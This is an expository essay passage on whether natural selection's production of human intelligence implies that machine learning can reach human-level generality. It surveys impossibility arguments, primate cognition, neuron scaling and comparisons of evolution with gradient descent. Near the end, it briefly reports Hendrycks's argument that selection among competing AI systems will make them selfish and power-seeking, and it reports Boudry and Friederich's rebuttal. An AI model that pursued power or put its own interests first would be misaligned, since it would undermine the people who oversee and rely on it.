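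A lack of guarantees does not mean that a system will fail. Natural selection shaped the human brain entirely in past environments, and there was no guarantee that it would work in new ones, yet people with that brain went on to fly aircraft and trade shares. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately, without preparation, to processes that are not ergodic. So by their own account, a physical system can cope with an unpredictable world without a complete mathematical model of it. They need a further reason to think that a machine would require such a model when a brain does not.

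### Modelling a brain and matching it

Some critics of the book argued that a computer could simulate the brain because it is a physical system. They cited the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, according to which a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this principle is a conjecture. They add that a simulation would need the right equations and the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, along with the brain's surroundings, which they say nobody can obtain. They are materialists and don't claim that a brain would be uncomputable if someone had all this information.

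This is a strong objection to simulating a brain particle by particle, but whole brain emulation doesn't require that. Molecules in a living brain constantly jostle at random without destroying its abilities, so those abilities cannot depend on the exact position of each particle, and an emulation could leave such details out.

Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment. But a brain cannot reliably predict its environment either. If the simulation coped with its environment as well as the brain did, it would be as intelligent by any test of ability.

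Engineers do not have to model a brain to match what it can do. Chess programs beat grandmasters, though their designers never had an accurate model of a grandmaster's brain. Natural selection produced human intelligence without a model of a brain. Landgrebe and Smith observe that drugs and disease damage thinking by disrupting only part of how the brain works, and infer that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system. Their observation shows that the brain depends on its parts, but a machine with a different design may not need equivalent parts.

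The strongest part of Landgrebe and Smith's case is their criticism of easy arguments for machine intelligence. Supporters of neural networks sometimes cite a theorem that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. As Landgrebe and Smith say, the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. It also assumes a fixed function, and nobody has shown that intelligent behaviour is one.

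Landgrebe and Smith go beyond this when they predict that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of words or symbols absent from their training. Researchers can check this with new, unpublished tests, and Landgrebe and Smith concede that models already perform measurably, though less well, on tests designed to prevent leaks. They also claim that much practical intelligence works below consciousness, and that no training data for it could ever exist. But robots can record such data through cameras and pressure sensors as they try things out. Collecting enough of it may be slow and costly, but it is not mathematically impossible.

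### A proof about learning from people

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue for a different limit. They accept, for the sake of argument, that human thought is a form of computation, but claim to prove that no one can produce a humanlike system by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them, with no errors in the data. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no larger than her computer's memory allows, that satisfies this condition:

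Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, Bₛ is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The bars give the number of behaviours in a set, and n measures how complex the situations are. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 would be humanlike, a random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the program has to beat that by a small margin, ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too fast. Dr Ingenia needs only a reasonable chance of finding such a program.

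A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps. If the time grew as 2ⁿ instead, the problem would take about 10³⁰ steps, and a computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years.

van Rooij and colleagues prove their theorem by linking Dr Ingenia's task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, someone receives pairs made up of a string of ones and zeros and a single extra digit. Either a short, fast program predicts the extra digit perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to find out which. It sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara has shown that it is intractable (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that a large class of hard problems has no fast solution).

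Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for her task. She could apply it to the pairs, test the resulting program on new pairs, and repeat this several times. If her best program did clearly better than guessing, a perfect predictor would have to exist. If it did not, a perfect predictor almost certainly would not exist. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her task is intractable, that AI systems built in the next few decades can at best be "decoys", and that building a mind piece by piece would be no easier.

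### What the proof assumes about people

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof is about a different problem from learning human behaviour. Dr Ingenia's examples are supposed to come from human behaviour, but to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, her method has to work on examples from any source that a fast program could generate, including sources unrelated to people. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on those other sources.

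The proof shows that no fast method can learn everything, which, as Guerzhoy notes, computer scientists had known since the 1980s. It does not show that such methods cannot learn human behaviour, which is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. A cryptographic hash function, by contrast, scrambles its input so thoroughly that no practical learner could work out the pattern from examples.

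Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would lead to false conclusions. Replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would leave the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then imply that no network can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, yet networks did so in 2012. It would even imply that a machine can't learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

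Those networks succeeded because their design suited photographs. Every learning method has such an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns over others when several fit the examples. The right bias can make a problem easy even if a blind search would be hopeless. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find a good bias for human-level AI, but says no one has proved that they won't.

A defender of the proof might reply that people can carry out algorithms, so a full record of their behaviour would contain some unlearnable patterns, such as messages in cipher. Guerzhoy answers that people usually work through such algorithms on paper, and that the record is easier to learn from if it includes the intermediate steps. If the record leaves out a secret key, nobody could learn the pattern, but he considers a problem with such a gap in its data unnatural. He thinks anyone repairing the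 proof must first define humanlike behaviour precisely, and he does not claim to have proved that machines can learn it.

In the main text of their paper, van Rooij and colleagues say little about evolution beyond a passing remark that computational models can help to test whether a mental capacity could have evolved. They do not discuss how natural selection produced human intelligence if the search for it is so hard. The existence of people does not refute the theorem, because Dr Ingenia's task is to match examples of human behaviour, and natural selection had no such examples to match.

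Engineers who want human-level generality don't need to imitate human behaviour. A machine can match people's abilities without using their methods, and a chess program would fail Dr Ingenia's test if it played better moves than any person. Even a repaired proof would therefore apply mainly to imitation. It would matter most for pretraining, which imitates human text, and less for reinforcement learning, which can reward success at a task whether or not the method is human. Defenders of the theorem could still say that natural selection needed a planet and billions of years, so its success doesn't show that the search is feasible for engineers.

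### If the brain is a mechanism

Chalmers replies to Penrose that engineers could build a device that used the same processes as the brain, and he gives Lucas and Dreyfus the same reply. Dreyfus allows that the brain may be a mechanism that works without explicit rules, and in principle such a mechanism could be artificial. Even Lucas grants that a sufficiently complicated construction of valves and relays might begin to have a mind of its own, in which case there would be two ways of bringing minds into the world. He would no longer call the result a machine, but this affects only its name.

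Anyone who gives this reply grants, at least for the sake of argument, that a program might not be enough. If Penrose were right about the physics, some of the brain's abilities might be out of reach for every digital computer, however large, and a simulation of evolution on such a computer could fail for the same reason. To build a different kind of device, engineers would have to discover which process in the brain matters and reproduce it. That would mean copying the brain more closely than most supporters of the evolutionary argument expect.

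The reply also places no limit on how lifelike the artificial system would have to be. If only living cells could produce intelligence, engineers might have to grow neurons in a laboratory and connect them to cameras and motors. That system would be artificial, so Chalmers's conclusion would be true, but the claim that intelligence needs a living brain would also be true.

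## Whether human intelligence differs in kind from other intelligence

Lucas and Dreyfus each named something in human thought that he believed a program would lack. Many people hold a broader and vaguer belief, that human intelligence is so unlike anything else in nature that only humans could have it. Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that the difference between human and animal minds is "one of degree and not of kind", and psychologists still disagree on whether he was right.

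A difference in kind could mean that people have an ability no other animal has, just as bats are the only mammals that can fly. This would not threaten the evolutionary argument much, because engineers might still build a machine with that ability. It could also mean that human thought depends on an ingredient that only a human being could ever contain, which would defeat the argument because no machine could have it.

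### The case against a special ingredient

The case against such an ingredient runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a physical organ.
2. It arose from the brain of an ape through small heritable changes over a few million years.
3. The known differences between human and ape brains are differences of size, arrangement and use.
4. None of these differences requires an ingredient that only humans could have.
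5. Therefore, there is no good reason to think that human intelligence depends on such an ingredient.

Dualists can accept that the brain is a physical organ, but they deny that it does all of a person's thinking, so they can reject the conclusion even if all four steps are true. Anyone else who believes in a special ingredient has to explain what it is, when it appeared in human evolution and why it could not exist anywhere else. The argument is not a proof, because the third step covers only the differences biologists have found so far.

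### A few million years and some new genes

AZoLifeSciences' *Complete Reference Genomes Unlocked for Six Ape Species* (2025) dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to about 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. At 25 years per generation, six million years is about 240,000 generations. Animals have been perceiving and moving for more than 500 million years, so the human line has been separate for little more than 1 per cent of that time. Natural selection had little time to build a new organ of thought from nothing, but it could change the size and development of parts that apes already had.

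Geneticists have identified some of these changes. According to *Shaping the Brain*, a gene called ARHGAP11B arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older one. Among living species, only humans have it. In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) put the gene into developing ferrets. The ferrets' brains then produced more basal radial glia, cells that divide to make neurons, and made neurons for longer. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* reports that when other researchers gave the gene to marmosets, small monkeys with a smooth cortex, the animals' neocortex grew larger and began to fold.

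A group of genes called NOTCH2NL also affects the number of neurons. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that people have three working versions, while other apes have a single version that does nothing. When researchers disabled two of the genes in human brain tissue grown in a dish, the dividing cells turned into neurons too early. The region of chromosome 1 that contains these genes affects brain growth. Of people missing a piece of it, 72 per cent have an abnormally small head, and 42 per cent of those with an extra copy have an abnormally large one.

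New genes can also work together. Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025), in *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*, tested two of them in embryonic mice and chimpanzee brain tissue. One gene increased the number of early dividing cells, and the other caused more of their daughter cells to become basal radial glia. Evolution also changed how existing genes work. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* compares tissue from humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, and finds changes specific to humans in the stretches of DNA that control the shape of these cells.

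All these changes affect how many cells a growing brain makes and how those cells develop, which supports the second and third steps of the argument. But the ferret and marmoset experiments measured tissue rather than behaviour, so they do not show that a larger cortex made the animals cleverer.

### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, asked whether the human brain has an unusual number of neurons for its size. Her team counted them with the method that researchers later used on birds. She found that a brain's mass, M, grows with its number of neurons, N, at a rate that depends on the group of animals:

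M ∝ N^1.55 for rodents

M ∝ N^1.06 for primates

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times heavier, because its neurons are also bigger. For primates, the increase is only about 11 times, so a large primate brain can hold many more neurons than a rodent brain of the same weight. The table compares the human brain with predictions for a rodent and a primate brain of the same weight, and with the brain of an African elephant.

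| Brain | Mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodent (predicted) | 1.5 kg | 12 billion | 2 billion |
| Primate (predicted) | 1.5 kg | 93 billion | 25 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4–5 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. It has 7 or 8 per cent fewer neurons than her scaling rule predicts for a primate brain of its size. The cortex makes up 82 per cent of the brain's mass but contains only 19 per cent of its neurons, a share similar to that in many other mammals. She describes the human cortex as slightly below expectations for a primate, but its 16 billion neurons are more than a third below the predicted 25 billion. This gap makes her scaling rule look less exact, but it does not support the idea that humans have exceptionally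 many cortical neurons for their brain size.

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, where they may help to control the trunk. This weakens the elephant as a counterexample to a link between neurons and intelligence. In an interview, Muehlhauser's *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), Herculano-Houzel infers that the number of neurons in the cortex is what limits an animal's cognitive abilities.

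The popular figure of 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of only four men, as Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting*. Given this small sample, he calculates that the average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same method, found an average of only 67 billion. Their brains were lighter, at about 1.3 kilograms, but the primate rule predicts about 81 billion neurons even for that weight. The uncertainty is large, but both samples averaged fewer neurons than the rule predicts.

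*Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas, so people have about three times as many as either. Herculano-Houzel estimates that gorillas also have about three times as many as baboons. Yet people seem to exceed gorillas in ability by much more than gorillas exceed baboons. She suggests that ability may increase faster than the number of neurons, because each new neuron can combine with many others, and may rise sharply once a brain passes some threshold. This would explain how a difference in quantity could look like a difference in kind, but she has no measurements of where a threshold lies.

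The arrangement of neurons may also matter. Smaers and Soligo argued that great apes and people differ from other primates partly in the connections of the prefrontal cortex. When Muehlhauser asked Herculano-Houzel about their study, she saw no conflict with her own work. Her rule relates the size of a brain region to its number of neurons, and a species can follow the rule in every region while devoting more neurons to some regions than to others. However, her team later found that the human prefrontal region has no larger a share of neurons than expected from other primates, as Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) reports.

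### Children and apes on the same tests

If people simply had more general intelligence than apes, young children should outperform apes at nearly everything. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this prediction in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), comparing 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans with 105 German children aged two and a half. Children of this age can talk but have had no schooling. The apes lived in sanctuaries or a care centre, in close contact with people.

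Each participant attempted 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in all. The physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward when its container moved, involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do. The table gives average success rates for each group of tasks and for some individual tasks.

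| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward after containers move | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did about twice as well on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with one another, and that children later use these skills to acquire the other distinctive features of human thought.

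The children also beat both ape species at three tasks about causes that did not require using a tool. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the human speciality might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The experimenters were human, which could have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no significant difference when apes interacted with their own species, and that the apes were bolder in the tests than the children.

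A more serious limitation is that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them. A tie with children this young does not show whether people's later advantage in physics or engineering comes from teaching or from continued brain growth.

The tests may also be too coarse to measure some important differences. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes. Ravens later did so too, on a similar set of tests. If the number of cortical neurons limits ability, apes should have done much better than monkeys. Either the tests fail to measure much of what apes can do, or neuron counts explain less than Herculano-Houzel hopes.

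### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that Darwin was wrong to think human and animal minds differ only in degree. Many animals can learn that two things look alike, but according to Penn and colleagues, only people can compare relations between things that don't look alike. A young child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. Penn and colleagues think the same ability underlies human reasoning about logic, unseen forces and other people's minds.

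Some experiments seem to refute claims that human intelligence differs in kind from other intelligence. In one common test, an animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and must choose BB rather than CD. If it sees two different objects, EF, it must choose GH rather than JJ. The right choice has the same relation between its objects as the first pair, but none of the same objects. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed versions of this test. Baboons and pigeons have also passed versions that used larger groups of objects.

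Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass by judging how varied each display looks, without any concept of sameness. One measure of variety is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of objects in the display that are of type i. A display of 16 identical icons has an entropy of 0, and one of 16 different icons has an entropy of 4. A matching pair of icons also has an entropy of 0, but a mismatched pair has an entropy of only 1. An animal that relies on variety should therefore find a mismatched pair much harder to recognise than a large mixed display.

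Joël Fagot and colleagues found this pattern when they tested two baboons and two people. Both species learned the task with 16 icons. When the experimenters cut the number of icons in the sample to two, the baboons fell to chance on displays of different icons but did as well as before on identical ones. The change hardly affected the people. This is good evidence about how those two baboons solved the task, but weaker evidence that no animal could ever learn to solve it the way people do, because an animal that can pass a test by a shortcut may still have the deeper ability.

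*Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* (Bownds, 2008) reports that other researchers responded to Penn and colleagues mainly with vigorous opposition. One critic, Wasserman (2008), suggested in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* that animals might reason better about relations if they first had the experiences that lead children to do so. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes evidence that chimpanzees have some grasp of other minds. When a person wrongly believes an object is in a certain place, chimpanzees look there in anticipation, even though they know the object is gone.

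In *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, Suddendorf (2008) argues that the gap looks so sharp because all our closest relatives are extinct. If Neanderthals and *Homo erectus* were still alive, psychologists might find a series of intermediate minds. His explanation is hard to check because nobody can give a reasoning test to an extinct species. But it shows that a wide gap between living species is poor evidence that evolution crossed it in one jump.

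Even if Penn and colleagues are right, human reasoning does not need a special ingredient. They accept that evolution contains no unbridgeable gaps. They describe the human advantage as coming closer to a physical symbol system, the computer science term for a machine that stores symbols and manipulates them by rules. To explain how a brain could do this, they use computer models that combine symbols with neural networks. Their theory therefore gives engineers another ability to build and some ideas about how to build it.

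However, it would weaken Moravec's argument from the several examples of intelligence in nature. If no crow or octopus reasons about relations as people do, their evolution shows that cleverness has arisen repeatedly, but people are still the only animals known to have this ability.

### Language

Most linguists also believe that human language differs in kind from animal communication. Some researchers think the only such difference is recursion, which lets a speaker put one phrase inside another, as in "the dog that chased the cat that stole the fish". Because speakers can repeat this process, a small vocabulary is enough to form an unlimited number of sentences.

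Language might also cause the gap that Penn and colleagues describe. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, finds their evidence about animals convincing but asks whether the gap comes from external symbol systems. A child who learns the word "same" can apply it to two colours, two songs or two arguments, and may begin to notice what such cases have in common. If this is how people acquire relational reasoning, much of the gap comes from what they learn. Penn and colleagues disagree, arguing that the gap is too deep for language or culture alone to explain.

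### Knowledge that builds up

The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that people are clever largely because they learn from one another. With Hannes Rakoczy, he imagined a child who grew up alone on a desert island. They expected the child's cognitive skills in adulthood to differ from those of other great apes "perhaps a little, but not very much".

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a similar case in *The Secret of Our Success*. His examples include European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861, when Robert Burke and William Wills were dying in the Australian interior, they were eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate. The Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that made it safe, and the explorers probably did not. Burke and Wills were intelligent and had a strong reason to solve the problem, but they lacked a method that earlier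 generations of Yandruwandha had worked out.

Much of what looks like individual brilliance depends on knowledge inherited from others. A schoolchild can multiply 47 by 36 on paper because people in India developed a convenient way of writing numbers many centuries ago. Isaac Newton built his theory of gravitation on Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which Kepler had found in Tycho Brahe's measurements. But thousands of educated people had access to the same work and did not discover gravitation, so inherited knowledge does not fully explain Newton's discovery.

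Culture also cannot explain the whole difference between people and apes. Chimpanzees pass on some habits, but their knowledge does not build up as human knowledge does. In the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, chimpanzees seldom learned from a demonstration, whereas the children usually did. A culture like ours needs brains that can absorb it, and those brains may in turn have depended on culture. Herculano-Houzel proposes that our ancestors could not have fed so many neurons without inventing cooking.

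This account complicates the first premise of the evolutionary argument. Natural selection gave children the ability to learn algebra, but people had to invent algebra itself. AI researchers who use an educated adult as their standard of human-level ability are therefore measuring the results of both natural selection and culture. Engineers do not have to repeat the cultural part if they can build a machine that learns from writing, where much of it is recorded. To match people fully, the machine would also have to add to what it had learned.

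### Abilities that once seemed to need a human mind

Lists of uniquely human abilities have a poor record. Anthropologists defined people as the toolmaking animal until 1960, when Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees strip the leaves from twigs and use them to catch termites. In his 1950 paper, Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were mostly built for one narrow job.

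Machines have since learned from experience, though nobody has shown that one enjoys strawberries. They have beaten the best players at chess and Go, and they now hold fluent conversations, which Hayes and Ford suspected might always be beyond them. Each success refutes the claim that the ability requires a human brain. Together, these successes make it reasonable to doubt similar claims about other abilities when the only evidence is that no machine has shown them yet.

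Machines' successes at particular tasks do not show that they will match people at everything. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. The program that beat the world champion in 1997 could do almost nothing except play chess. Its win showed that superb chess does not require general intelligence, so it was a smaller step towards human-level generality than Hofstadter would have expected.

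The record is also a biased sample, because people remember the confident denials that turned out to be wrong, and engineers have tended to succeed first at tasks where success is easy to define and score. So the abilities that remain may be harder than the ones machines have matched. Forecasters who expected machines to match human abilities soon, such as I. J. Good, have often been wrong as well.

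After a machine succeeds at a task, critics often say that the task never required real intelligence. That was a fair conclusion about chess. But a critic who reaches it every time will never count anything as evidence against human uniqueness. Critics can avoid this by naming in advance an ability that would count and a test of it that a narrow program could not pass.

### Natural but hard to make

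Human intelligence could be hard to build even if it has no special ingredient. A bacterium is a physical object that evolved by natural selection, yet nobody has made a living one entirely from nonliving chemicals. Biologists conclude from this that even a very small cell has a great many parts that have to work together, not that bacteria contain something magical.

*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution* attributes the size and structure of the human brain mainly to changes in a few regulators, which extended the rapid growth of the fetal brain into early infancy. A few mutations could enlarge an ape's brain to human size only because nervous systems had already been evolving for hundreds of millions of years. The short time since the split from chimpanzees can therefore mislead engineers about how hard it is to build human-level intelligence. Engineers who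 begin without anything like an ape's brain may have to reproduce much of that earlier development, or find a way around it.

The same article raises the question of why other lineages did not evolve comparable intelligence if the changes were so simple. The drawbacks of a large brain may be part of the answer, and so may luck. Either way, the absence of a special ingredient makes a machine with human-level generality possible, but engineers cannot infer from it how many attempts they will need to make one.

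## How far machine learning resembles natural selection

Engineers build today's leading AI systems mainly by training, an automatic search for good parameters. Natural selection was an automatic search too. If the two work in much the same way, evolution's success is evidence that training can also produce human-level generality. Otherwise, that evidence has to come from what trained systems can do.

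### One step of each method

Gradient descent changes a network's parameters, θ, by this rule:

θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

Here L is the error, and its gradient ∇L is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. The learning rate, α, sets the size of the step. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and an error of a² + 3b². At a = 2 and b = 1, the error is 7 and the slopes are 2a = 4 and 6b = 6. With α = 0.1, one step takes a to 1.6 and b to 0.4, and the error falls to 3.04.

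Evolution strategies, a family of evolutionary algorithms, manage without the slopes. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used this version:

θ ← θ + α × (1/nσ) × Σ Fᵢεᵢ

The computer makes n variants of the model by adding σεᵢ to the parameters, where εᵢ is a list of random numbers and σ sets the size of the mutations. It then gives each variant a score, Fᵢ, which in this example is the error with a minus sign, so that a higher score is better. The sum moves the parameters towards the variants that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

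Salimans and colleagues tested mutations in mirrored pairs, each the exact opposite of the other. With σ = 0.1, two pairs might turn out like this:

| Random numbers | Variant (a, b) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5 | 2.1, 1.05 | 7.72 |
| −1, −0.5 | 1.9, 0.95 | 6.32 |
| −1, 1 | 1.9, 1.1 | 7.24 |
| 1, −1 | 2.1, 0.9 | 6.84 |

From these scores, the formula estimates the slopes of the error as 2.5 and 2.75, while the true slopes are 4 and 6. A step with the same learning rate takes a to 1.75 and b to 0.725, and the error falls from 7 to 4.64. Progress is slower, but four scores alone were enough to find a useful direction. With more variants, the estimate would approach the true slopes.

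### What blind variation costs

Each pair of variants measures the slope in only one random direction. With a billion parameters, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the steepest one, so a pair reveals very little. For small mutations, the expected squared error of the estimate, as a fraction of the gradient's squared length, is

(d + 1)/n

where d is the number of parameters and n is now the number of mirrored pairs. To get the typical error down to a tenth of the gradient's length, this fraction has to be 0.01. That takes 300 pairs for two parameters and about 100 billion pairs for a billion parameters. Backpropagation finds all billion slopes together. Salimans and colleagues say that doing without it saves about two thirds of the computation in each trial, so it costs only about as much as two extra trials.

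The formula sometimes overstates how badly blind search does, because mistakes in directions that hardly affect the error do no harm. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a second copy of every input. It has twice as many parameters, but the problem is no harder. In their tests, larger networks did slightly better than small ones.

They compared their method with a standard gradient-based form of reinforcement learning on 51 Atari games. Evolution strategies did better on 23 games and worse on 28, and typically needed three to ten times as much data to match the older method. This handicap is much smaller than the formula suggests, partly because when rewards come late, the estimates of gradient methods become noisier as the series of actions gets longer, while those of evolution strategies do not. Natural selection also acts on the result of a long series of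 actions, because an animal's number of offspring depends on everything it did in its life.

### When mutation amounts to gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that an even simpler kind of evolution follows the gradient on average. It uses a single network:

1. Change every parameter by a small random amount.
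2. If the error does not rise, keep the change.
3. If the error rises by ΔU, keep the change with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise undo it. A larger β makes the test stricter.
4. Repeat.

For very small mutations of typical size σ, the parameters x then follow

dx/dt = −(βσ²/2)∇U + random noise

where U is the error and t counts the proposed mutations. Apart from the noise, this is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If the network keeps only changes that do not raise the error, it still moves along the gradient on average, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

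Mutation can match gradient descent on average but be much less efficient. With β = 1 and σ = 0.01, the learning rate is 0.00005, so the network needs about 2,000 proposed mutations to match one step of gradient descent at a rate of 0.1. Over those mutations, noise would typically shift each parameter by about 0.45, which is roughly the length of the gradient descent step in the two-parameter example.

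Biologists use a similar equation for whole populations. In 1979 Russell Lande showed that, under simplifying assumptions, selection changes a population's average traits by G∇ln W, where W is average fitness and G describes the heritable variation in each trait and how the traits vary together. Selection therefore also moves a population up a slope, but only in directions in which the population has heritable variation.

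These results don't cover all evolutionary change. Whitelam and colleagues say that schemes which alter a network's layout, or in which members of a population interact, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Both can occur in natural selection. For instance, the gene ARHGAP11B arose through the partial copying of another gene, rather than through a tiny adjustment to an existing number.

The mathematical comparison also covers only the search methods, not the spaces they search or how the results are scored. Natural selection searched among genomes, scored by the offspring they produced. Gradient descent searches among the possible weights of a network people designed, scored by an error measure people chose. A smooth path to intelligence through genomes does not guarantee one through network weights.

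### Evolution as a restricted form of learning

The computer scientist Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asked which mechanisms natural selection could produce in a realistic time, with a realistic population and without unlikely luck. In his model, an organism meets conditions x₁ to xₙ, each of which is either high (+1) or low (−1). They might be the levels of different proteins in a cell. For every combination of conditions there is a best response, f(x), and the organism makes some response, r(x). Its performance is

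Perf = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

where D(x) is how often each combination occurs. Right responses add to the total and wrong ones subtract from it, so performance lies between −1 and 1. Selection can act only on an estimate of this total, from a limited number of experiences. It has no access to a list of which responses were wrong.

Suppose the best response is high only when x₁ and x₄ are both high, and all combinations are equally common. An organism that always responds high scores −0.5. A mutation that makes it respond high only when x₁ is high raises the score to 0.5, and another that makes it require x₄ as well raises it to 1. Valiant proves that evolution can efficiently reach any rule of this type from any starting point when all combinations are equally common.

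He also proves that some simple rules cannot evolve. Suppose the best response is high when an odd number of conditions in some hidden group are high. An organism that uses the wrong group is right exactly half the time and scores 0, even if its group is wrong by only one condition. With 50 conditions there are about 10¹⁵ possible groups, and all but the right one score 0, so the scores don't show which groups are nearly right. A learner that could examine each experience separately would find the group easily, because each experience supplies an equation and a little over 50 equations are usually enough. Gradient descent, as engineers normally run it, also does badly on large hidden groups, because the error surface is almost flat.

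In *The Learning Power of Evolution*, Feldman and Valiant describe Vitaly Feldman's 2008 result, which shows exactly how restricted Valiant's model of evolution is. Evolution in this model can learn exactly what a learner could learn if it were told only how closely each of its guesses correlates with the right answer. A less restricted learner could also find out, for example, how often the right answer is high when x₃ is low. If the mix of experiences is fixed and known in advance, the restriction hardly matters, and every type of rule that researchers know how to learn from this broader information can also evolve. If one evolutionary mechanism has to work for every possible mix, the restriction is severe. Kanade (2011), in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*, reports that evolution then can't make even modest progress on some basic types of rule, such as responding when a weighted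 total of conditions is high enough.

This theory gives the evolutionary argument some support. Anything that can evolve in Valiant's sense can also be learned with resources that do not grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so a learning program that had the same experiences could acquire it too. But those experiences are a large part of what natural selection had, and the resources needed can still be enormous. Valiant also suggests that evolution went through a series of stages, each with a target that the environment and earlier stages happened to bring within reach. His proofs remove the need for luck within a stage, but they do not show that a series of stages was likely to lead to intelligence.

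### Who or what does the selecting

An error measure or reward written by engineers takes the place of natural selection during a training run, while people do the selecting from one AI system to the next. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich examine this second kind of selection in reply to Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection among competing AI systems will make them selfish and power-seeking.

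Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development has the variation, heredity and unequal reproduction that natural selection requires. But dog breeding also meets these conditions, which don't specify where the variation comes from or who decides which variants survive. Boudry and Friederich therefore follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in asking how closely a process resembles the standard biological cases. They call AI development a process of domestication. AI developers can predict some of the effects of a change before they make it. They copy ideas from their rivals, so lineages merge as well as branch, and they sometimes replace a whole design at once. Boudry and Friederich also point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing in the wild.

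The differences between machine learning and natural selection that matter for what AI systems will want also affect what they will be able to do. Developers can keep improving a system's reasoning even if each improvement at first takes more resources than it returns, which natural selection could never do. But the more people direct the process, the more its results depend on their skill, so its success becomes evidence about engineers rather than about blind search.

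### What passes to the next generation

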